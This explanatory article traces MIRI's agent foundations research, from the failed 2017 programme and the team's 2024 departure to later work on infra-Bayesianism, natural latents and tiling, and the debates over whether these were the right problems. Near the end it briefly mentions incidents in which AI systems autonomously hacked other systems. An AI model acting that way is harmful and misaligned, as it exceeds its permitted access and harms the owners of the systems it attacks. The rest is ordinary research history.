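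In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's new assessment of the private research that had excited him most, an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. He wrote that it "has, at this point, largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there". He was unsure whether the cause was "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory".

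Soares also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard the alignment problem seemed. When time is short, it can make sense to drop a project that might eventually succeed and look for one that could succeed in time. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue the project would have left them less time to find a better plan.

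MIRI's spending had risen every year while its leaders' view of the programme got worse:

| Year | MIRI's total spending | What its leaders said about the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | They were starting to explore new directions |
| 2018 | About $3.5 million | None of them expected the research "to die soon" |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Progress was slower than expected but steady |
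| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | It had "largely failed" |

By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser, so money was not the immediate problem. Some of the staff who had worked on the programme left, some tried to rescue parts of it, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI had no new plan ready, and its leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives that other researchers had proposed.

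### Which research MIRI scaled back

Some readers took the statement to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, corrected one of them in an online discussion, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017 and that its projects on agent foundations and embedded agency were continuing.

The December 2020 announcement supports him. It calls Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism MIRI's most interesting public work of the year and reports a large update to *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant presented finite factored sets the following year. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update also treats the two programmes as separate.

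The mistake is easy to make, because both programmes looked for basic theory and Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had contributed to both. The reader whom Bensinger corrected replied that they had used "agent foundations" broadly, to mean any attempt to understand agency from the ground up. In that sense, MIRI had given up its favourite approach. But the statement was not a judgement on logical induction, decision theory or MIRI's other published work.

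In 2021 and 2022, MIRI gave what it called "smaller-scale support" to both programmes while its leaders looked for better plans, so agent foundations did not become the main focus again. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it before the team left in 2024.

### An employee's view in 2025

During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, a reader asked which of its past projects had succeeded and which had failed. A MIRI employee replied, stressing that this was a personal opinion and not the institute's position. The employee thought the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought that a "research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea, had been the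 right bet but had led to essentially nothing.

This push may have been the 2017 programme, though no public source confirms or rules this out. The description fits, MIRI's staff was at its largest in 2020, and the 2024 strategy update uses similar wording, "the research push we began in 2017". But the dates fit badly, because MIRI's leaders had stopped focusing on the 2017 programme by December 2020 and described 2021 as a year of smaller projects and of searching for a plan. The employee may have misremembered the dates or been thinking of one of the experiments that followed.

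One of the employee's general lessons was that small, clear projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones. That would favour a small team working on a precise question over many people working towards a broad aim. However, this is one insider's impression, given in answer to a question about why anyone should give MIRI money. The praise for agent foundations concerns the quality and influence of its ideas, and is compatible with work on several of its central questions having stalled.

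### Did more staff make a difference?

The 2017 programme counts against the simplest form of the labour-limited explanation. MIRI believed it could turn engineers' work into progress, hired the engineers, and did not get the results it expected. Soares's remarks in 2019 suggest that the slow part was conceptual, which fits the insight-limited explanation. He was spending his time finding the right way to think about problems, a task that an extra Haskell programmer can't easily take over.

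But the test was short, because only two of the new research staff had joined by late November 2018 and most of them had at most two years before MIRI's leaders gave up. MIRI's figures also cover the whole research team, so they don't show how many people worked on the programme. Some of the new staff had other projects. Kmett was mainly trying to improve programming languages, and Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, worked on a different approach to alignment.

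Spending is an even worse measure of effort. Some of the increase went to workshops and higher salaries. In 2020 MIRI spent more than it had predicted, largely because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took other precautions during the pandemic.

A shortage of serial time could also explain the outcome. In a 2018 document, MIRI had argued that stating the alignment problem precisely was probably a serial task, because some confusions clear up only after others have. If so, more engineers could run the experiments faster but could not produce an idea before the ideas it depended on. MIRI also promised in that document that engineers would speed up the research, but it never explained how much of the work they could speed up.

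The programme may also have been a bad choice. MIRI was looking for an alternative to the method that nearly every AI company used, and it did not expect the alternative to be cheaper or easier. Even if the programme had succeeded completely, MIRI would still have had to persuade developers to switch.

Soares was unsure whether to blame the theory or his team's handling of it. No one else can find out without seeing the theory, the code and the failed experiments, which remain secret. Another group could try again if the theory was sound and MIRI handled it badly, but if it was wrong, a short account of the error could save that group several years.

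Soares and his co-authors had published such an account for corrigibility in 2015, and researchers outside MIRI later built on it. MIRI had good reason to be careful with the 2017 programme, since even a failed theory might contain something dangerous. But nobody outside the institute can look for the mistake while the details stay private.

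## The end of the team in 2024 and the work that went on elsewhere

The agent foundations team outlasted MIRI's 2017 programme by three and a half years. When the team left in June 2024, MIRI's leaders blamed a shortage of time rather than a failed theorem or the wrong question. Former members and outsiders continued the research, some from quite different starting points, so their results help to show whether the subject itself was stuck.

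### From research to policy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction.

Until recently, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that people should not attempt alignment until they had become smarter, for example by running human minds on computers.

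Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities. In a dissent included in the announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. MIRI also promised in the announcement that its alignment research would continue.

Five months later, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June. Rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. It praised the team for "some stellar work".

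This decision depended on the pace of the research as well as the time left. In January, MIRI had written that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. A team close to its goal might have kept its leaders' support even with only a few years left. But the estimate could be right even if all the team's questions were worth answering.

One reader of the newsletter asked why an institute that wanted to pause AI would stop supporting research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The employee still thought it was good that the work existed.

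### Looking for a new home

Abram Demski described the departure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The discussions that led to it had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took up more. A little over a month after leaving, Demski had no funding and had opened a page for monthly donations. One reader calculated that a salary would require hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available.

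People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue the same research, and Demski chose to focus on tiling. The aim was to find conditions under which an AI would keep its safety-relevant properties when it modified itself, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI. Demski also wanted to work more openly. In Demski's experience, secrecy slowed research considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some people at MIRI believed the opposite.

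The team did not immediately become a new organisation. Someone helping its members find a legal sponsor wrote in the newsletter discussion that they had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. This person had at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, but came to believe the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own direction. The most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Another participant thought this was the right way to start, because pressing the researchers to agree on a plan might stop them exploring.

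### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had been developing infra-Bayesianism since 2020, so their programme did not depend on the team. Infra-Bayesianism addresses a problem described in *Embedded Agency*, that an agent smaller than its world can't have a complete and correct hypothesis about it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete and still be true, because it is a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

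The simplest version uses a credal set C, which is a closed, convex set containing at least one distribution. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The agent gives each action a the value

v(a) = min E_P[reward from a], taken over all distributions P in C,

and chooses the action with the highest value. In other words, it works out the lowest average reward that each action could bring and picks the action for which this is highest.

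Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone offers it these bets:

| Choice | Expected gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Win $1 on heads, lose $1 on tails | 2p − 1 | −$0.20, at p = 0.4 |
| Win $2 on heads, lose $1 on tails | 3p − 1 | +$0.20, at p = 0.4 |
| Win $2 on tails, lose $1 on heads | 2 − 3p | +$0.20, at p = 0.6 |

The agent declines the even bet and will take either of the last two. It values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 on tails at 40 cents, but it values the two together at $1. A Bayesian with a single estimate of p would give the tickets individual values that add up to $1.

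The earlier reasoner who considered only 40% and 60% never settled on either when the coin was fair, because both hypotheses were false. The hypothesis "between 40% and 60%" is true of a fair coin, and it stays true even if someone secretly changes the coin's bias within that range before every toss. The agent can still count on an average of at least 20 cents a toss from the bet it takes. This guarantee holds even if every complete description the agent can think of is false, as long as one of its partial descriptions is true. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, which is outside the range, the bet on tails would lose an average of 10 cents a toss.

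### Remembering what did not happen

An agent that plans for the worst case can change its mind in a way it would have wanted to rule out. Suppose a machine is type A or type B, and the agent has no basis for assigning a probability to either. A light on the machine turns red or green with equal probability. If it turns red, a type A machine pays $10 and a type B machine pays nothing. If it turns green, the agent chooses between X, which pays $6 if the machine is type B and nothing otherwise, and Y, which pays $2 in either case.

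Before the light comes on, the plan to choose X is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 if the machine is type A and 0.5 × $6 = $3 if it is type B, so its worst case is $3. The plan to choose Y is worth $6 or $1, so its worst case is $1, and the agent should plan to choose X. But if the light turns green and the agent ignores the red case, the worst case is $0 for X and $2 for Y, so it switches to Y.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by pairing each distribution, scaled by the probability of what the agent has seen, with a fixed amount b. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent adds the expected reward from that possibility to b. After green, b is $5 for type A and zero for type B. X is then worth $5 or $3, and Y is worth $6 or $1, so the agent keeps to its plan. Updateless decision theory also requires an agent to keep to earlier plans, but infra-Bayesianism gives the agent an explicit rule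 for updating its beliefs.

### Learning quickly enough

An agent also has to learn which of its hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study this as a game in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. An opponent secretly picks a hypothesis that assigns a credal set to each action. In each round, the learner chooses an action, the opponent picks any distribution from that action's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.

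Let V* be the highest average reward per round that someone who knew the hypothesis, but not the opponent's later choices, could guarantee. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

Kosoy had already found a method for a large class of such games whose regret after T rounds grows in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, the regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy thought the work mattered mainly because it improved understanding of such bounds and increased confidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable. But the method had no guarantee on how long a computer would need to run it.

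In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a method that runs in polynomial time for a special case. Each hypothesis in this case is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. They explain the idea with a simpler algorithm:

1. The learner keeps a region of combinations of action and average outcome that it currently considers possible. The region starts small.
2. If the region allows no outcome at all for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best worst case within the region.
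3. It repeats the action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

Because the region starts small, the learner at first underestimates how bad things can get. It tries promising actions and corrects itself when the results are worse than expected. It only has to enlarge the region a small number of times, and it never needs to learn about outcomes that the opponent doesn't use. This simpler version has regret of about T^(2/3), which the full method improves to about √T.

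Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. They called their work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need.

They want such learners partly because of a problem that reflective oracles had addressed only for idealised agents. If two players each try to learn the other's strategy from a list, the best learning strategy may not be on the list, in which case at least one player has no correct hypothesis about its opponent. A partial description of the opponent might be enough.

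### The first working agent

A program that follows these rules appeared nearly six years after the theory. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built it during a mentoring programme, tested it on small problems, and reported the results in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When they gave the program a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

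In one test, an infra-Bayesian agent chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. The probabilities could change unpredictably at every step. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per pull instead of 0.3. Some Bayesian agents chose the first lever, but only because Aryal and colleagues had given them beliefs that favoured it. A Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the possible values would also have chosen the second. The infra-Bayesian agent kept pulling the second lever even if the first paid more for a long time, because an opponent could be trying to lure it into switching.

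Another test did contain traps. One lever paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% lever could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for it.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
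| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent protected itself against a badly wrong starting belief but had no advantage over a Bayesian agent with a correct one. When most worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret about 100 times as large.

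Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But the researchers had told it the predictor's accuracy and how the predictor would respond to each policy, so it did not have to work out what would happen if a fixed program chose differently, the question MIRI's decision theory was stuck on.

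The program handles only single-step decisions with a few possible outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Its regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The program shows that a computer can carry out the infra-Bayesian rules, but not yet that they are useful in a realistic setting.

### When two minds share a concept

John Wentworth and David Lorell started from concepts rather than decisions. MIRI's 2014 agenda had included the problem of how a goal could keep its meaning when a machine's model of physics changed. Wentworth and Lorell asked more broadly when one mind can be sure of finding its own concepts in another mind's model of the same world. Two models can make identical predictions but contain entirely different explanations for them.

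A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
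- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions, each large enough to give a precise temperature reading. You can find the temperature from either region, so redundancy very nearly holds. The molecules also collide so chaotically that, once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

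Other facts about the gas fail one of the conditions. You can't learn the speed of a particular molecule on the left by examining the right, so that speed fails redundancy. You can usually tell from either region whether the gas is above 20°C, but this fact fails mediation, because a more exact temperature reading on the left would still improve your predictions about the right.

Now suppose Alice explains the gas by its temperature and Bob explains it by some other variable. They make the same predictions about the two regions, and Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's variable must determine the temperature:

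1. Alice can work out the temperature from the left region alone or from the right region alone, so it is information that the regions share.
2. Bob's variable accounts for all the information that the regions share.
3. So anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out the temperature from it.

They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the full state of the left region as his variable, since nothing else about that region could then help predict the right. If Alice's concept must be recoverable from any variable Bob might use, it must therefore be recoverable from the left region alone. The same argument applies to the right region, so the concept must satisfy the redundancy condition.

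Bob's variable may contain more information than Alice's. If both are natural latents, each determines the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two majorities will usually match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

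The result partly answers the 2014 question. If a goal refers to a natural latent, and a new theory explains everything that the relevant parts of the world have in common, then the old concept can be recovered from the new theory. But this holds only if the two minds make the same predictions about those parts and agree on how to divide them. Some parts of the world have no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the concept inside a real neural network.

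Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that people and AI systems share many concepts, such as the recognisable concepts that other researchers have found inside neural networks. This evidence makes their question more pressing but does not test their two conditions. Robert Adragna, a member of a newer research group called Dovetail, has been studying whether existing language models learn natural latents. He noted that any dataset may contain a vast number of natural latents because, for example, the dogs in any subset of a collection have something in common. Ten dogs form 1,023 non-empty subsets, and a useful theory would have to explain why people have a word for "dog" but not for most of these subsets.

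Another fellow at Dovetail doubted that the world has a single best set of concepts to find. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, this fellow argued that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales. Even explaining heat by the motion of molecules, a textbook success, involves choices that depend on the observer. AI systems may resemble each other because they learn from the same human data. If so, the theorem could still be true, but natural latents would be a less reliable guide to the concepts of an AI trained on different data.

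### A new group with an old question

Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail with Alfred Harwood. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair set aside functional decision theory, partly because MIRI had already worked on it so much. The agenda was instead to define optimisation and agency for any physical system, using examples such as evolution, a ball rolling downhill and a bottle cap that keeps water in. Altair expected even small results to take years, as they do in a doctorate.

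Some of Dovetail's work concerns what an effective agent must know. Harwood wrote a detailed explanation of a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. According to the theorem, each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of disorder than the best controller that acts without observing it.

Cifuentes (2026) proved a related result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, written during a Dovetail fellowship. An earlier theorem had shown that any agent that performs almost optimally on a wide enough range of goals must contain an approximate model of its surroundings, which an outsider can recover by watching its choices. Suppose you ask the agent to make a door open either more than k times in 100 pushes or at most k times, whichever it prefers. A competent agent will pick the likelier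 goal, so the value of k at which it switches shows how often it expects the door to open.

The earlier theorem applied only to agents that never choose at random and can see their whole environment. Cifuentes removed both restrictions and reduced the range of goals that the agent has to be good at. The new conditions are closer to those of real AI systems, though such systems would still have to be as competent as the theorem requires.

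Newcomers at Dovetail have also been slow to become productive. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* reports that the first fellows spent most of their time learning the existing ideas, as participants in an earlier three-month project had. Dovetail (2025) then offered ten-week places that it could extend to a full year, and planned for about four to six people besides its leaders.

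### Money and people

Several small funders now support this research. Wentworth and Lorell thanked two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has supported Dovetail and Kosoy and Appel's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

Kosoy reported in an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, that CORAL's researchers had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. MIRI had provided some of this in a grant directly to Kosoy, so it was still willing to support theoretical work outside its own team. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for a year, but the request raised nothing. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy wrote that the programme still had more "shovel-ready open problems"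 than researchers.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough idea of the field's size. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time researchers | Papers listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's programme, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions, including natural latents | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling | 1–10 | 4 |
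| Other agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |

Shallow Review estimated that 100 to 200 people were working on reverse engineering neural networks, compared with at most 23 in total on the three theoretical programmes with estimates.

### Faster, but on different questions

The pace of results seems to have picked up, although there is no comparable count of papers from before 2024. The new tiling theorems, the world-model theorem, the first infra-Bayesian agent, the first efficient infra-Bayesian learner and Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents all appeared between March 2025 and October 2026. MIRI's decision to close its team explains little of this. Infra-Bayesianism was already four years old by then, and Wentworth and Lorell had published the idea of natural latents and its main theorems in December 2023. Neither programme came from people who lost their jobs in June 2024.

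The former team members whose work is public have made slower progress on the older problems. Demski's tiling paper came out nine months after the team left, but its most ambitious theorem depends on assumptions that nobody knows how to meet. Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, has written a paper on a theory called condensation. Harwood found the paper impressive but hard to read, and several people, including Demski, have written explanations of it. One explanation compares condensation with natural latents, so researchers with different starting points may be converging on the question of what makes a good concept.

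The new programmes partly fit the insight-limited explanation, since each grew from the ideas of one or two people. But those ideas then produced work that others could take up. Fifteen people, most of them outside the field's established groups, built the infra-Bayesian agent. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a theorem about natural latents, then found a proof themselves just before Harwood and a colleague at Dovetail began to look for one. In a discussion of *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural*, they admitted that they had wrongly believed one step was already proved, the sort of mistake that more readers can help catch.

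No developer is known to have used any of this work in a real AI system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for AI agents, cites Cifuentes's theorem, but only as related research. The theory of natural latents may be the easiest to try, because its authors say one can quickly check a dataset for natural latents. Applying such a test to the inside of a trained model would show whether people recognise the concepts it finds.

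## Were these the right problems?

Critics who think MIRI chose the wrong problems have reasons beyond the work's lack of practical use, but they disagree about what the mistake was. Some think the problems were too remote from real AI, because MIRI studied idealised reasoners while companies trained neural networks. Others think the problems were too easy, because researchers chose questions they could already express mathematically and avoided the ones that mattered most.

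### What the reviewers said in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently begun to fund AI safety, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found the work hard to judge, so they organised a review of five recent results. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews.

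Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. More tentatively, it judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it could fund. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together matched what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

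The sample did not represent MIRI's best work over its whole history. Open Philanthropy had asked for results from newer staff, to see what another hire might contribute, and wanted to avoid papers Christiano had co-written. The review therefore left out the probabilistic logic of 2013 and the work on cooperation by proof.

One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did impress the reviewers. It dealt with software that updates itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. They automated the step in which each version accepts a slightly weaker successor, using HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. Their method allows a chain of successors of any chosen length, though longer chains need stronger assumptions about the existence of very large infinite sets.

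In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that the two had not tried their method on any actual self-updating program.

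The two advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that the problem would arise in practice. One expected AI systems to reason heuristically, using logic when it helps, rather than by proving theorems. The other thought a system that judged its own reliability from experience, as people do, would probably avoid the difficulty. That adviser still considered the paper about as promising as other proposals for AI safety research, most of which were speculative too.

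The two papers on logical uncertainty that led to logical induction did worse. According to MIRI (2016), the reviewers thought neither result was important and the research was unlikely to lead anywhere. One reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. An adviser questioned the connection with safety, since a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is appropriately uncertain.

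By then, Garrabrant had combined the ideas from the two earlier papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed the combined result, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Soares agreed that neither earlier paper was compelling by itself. He had predicted an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would think well of one and a 20% chance for the other.

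The reviewers were therefore wrong about whether the research would lead anywhere, but they may still have been right about its value for safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, partly to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical of the research's value.

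### Why MIRI used logic

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to the criticism that the work was remote by explaining why MIRI studied proof-based agents. He expected that advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because a theory of reasoning about programs needs to express statements such as "this program outputs 7", and mathematicians already had good tools for doing so. Garrabrant and Demski later said that the 2014 agenda's use of logic was likewise not a forecast that advanced AI would be logic-based.

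On this view, the theorem-prover is a simple case that makes a general difficulty easy to see. Soares argued that heuristics don't remove the difficulty, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He agreed with the adviser who thought a reasoner using probabilities could avoid the paradoxes. People more or less trust themselves, after all, and MIRI wanted to turn that observation into a theory.

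One adviser had suggested easier ways around Gödel's result. An agent could use extra axioms to trust a fixed number of generations, or it could improve its parts separately under simple rules. Soares replied that MIRI had tried improving parts separately and found it did not help. He said that trusting a fixed number of generations would work in a sense, but it would treat a symptom without explaining why the best available models of reasoning fail when applied to themselves.

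Soares thought the real disagreement was about strategy. He believed that aligning a very capable system would be much harder without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people built first. The second belief has not held up well. MIRI's 2017 programme to find an alternative to gradient descent failed, while the leading companies continued to train neural networks.

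### Daniel Dewey's estimate

Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda during the review. In 2017 he published a personal assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its work on world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-trust.

Dewey began with the best argument for the research that he could reconstruct. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. If its designers lack a satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. They should therefore understand reasoning first. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed argument, but no version both persuaded them and captured MIRI's views.

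Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI, the model of an ideal agent outside its world, should have been a likely example. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him it inspired them, but MIRI was promising much more than that.

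He also doubted that the theories would carry over to practical systems. An approximation fast enough to run might lose the properties that made the ideal version attractive. Someone might correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or why it fails.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which helps researchers design and justify practical methods. He also cited the C programming language to show how a small early choice can have lasting effects. Its designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security flaws as a result. The example supports thinking carefully before building, but C's designers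 could have avoided the problem without a general theory of computation.

Dewey was also concerned that few AI researchers supported the work. He considered whether this was only because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. He accepted that explanation for decision theory, where he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance even though few philosophers had taken it up. (He was writing two years before MacAskill published his critique.) But AI researchers had taken an interest in corrigibility and value specification, which MIRI had also promoted, so its style could not fully explain their indifference to the rest.

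Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, later criticised Open Philanthropy for relying on the research taste of people who did not yet take advanced AI seriously. This is a reasonable objection to judging the research by how many AI researchers in general supported it. It applies less to the technical advisers, who did take the risks seriously and whose opinion Dewey said probably influenced him most.

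Finally, Dewey was about 75% confident that research on another approach was more promising than MIRI's. Developers could train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and to consult people when it is unsure. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Christiano had argued that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human wishes. Even a vague understanding is enough to know that the user does not want to be killed, and a system that is roughly right will ask questions and accept correction.

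Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if others did little alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other approaches to provide much of the same help. That was still high enough for him to want somebody to pursue the theory, especially since few other funders would support it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

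Dewey was right to doubt that advanced AI would be built from axioms, but it is less clear that human approval can make such AI safe. When a commenter wrote in 2026 that practical safety research had become surprisingly good, Ngo replied that this was strange to say after recent incidents in which AI systems had autonomously hacked other systems.

### Is rationality like momentum or fitness?

Ngo had once been among the doubters. The wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality* credits him with introducing that phrase in September 2018. He used it for the belief that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, and he thought this belief lay behind much of the enthusiasm for agent foundations. The entry also notes that people don't agree on what the dispute is about.

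Ngo suspected that rationality was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists depend on the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for a giraffe's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of them anyone has built.

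One reader replied with a story about early astronomers. Some insist that planets move in perfect circles, while others say that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the laws of planetary motion, while the second group has nothing to try next. Ngo answered that the story works because it is about planets. If the question were what makes people happy or what makes start-ups succeed, he said, the group with elegant equations might waste decades while the other learned from experiments.

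Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness too, but he didn't think this settled whether people need to understand it. Biologists would not give up the idea of fitness just because it lacks a formula. Another participant replied that MIRI also had to believe that there was more to learn about ideal agents, that the knowledge would help people build AI they understood better, and that it would come in time to affect real systems. By 2024, MIRI's leaders no longer believed the knowledge would come in time.

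By 2025 Ngo had come to hold something close to the view he had criticised, and in 2026 he described himself as an agent foundations researcher who had dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety. He now argues that great theories seem impossible until someone finds them. Before Newton or Darwin, a sensible person could have said that motion or life was too complicated for a simple explanation.

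Ngo also argues that science advances when new concepts fit together and replace an older way of seeing a subject, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at this. Most of the rest improves existing systems step by step, and he thinks some of it has helped make AI more powerful without making it much safer. He acknowledged that he could seem to be promoting his own field.

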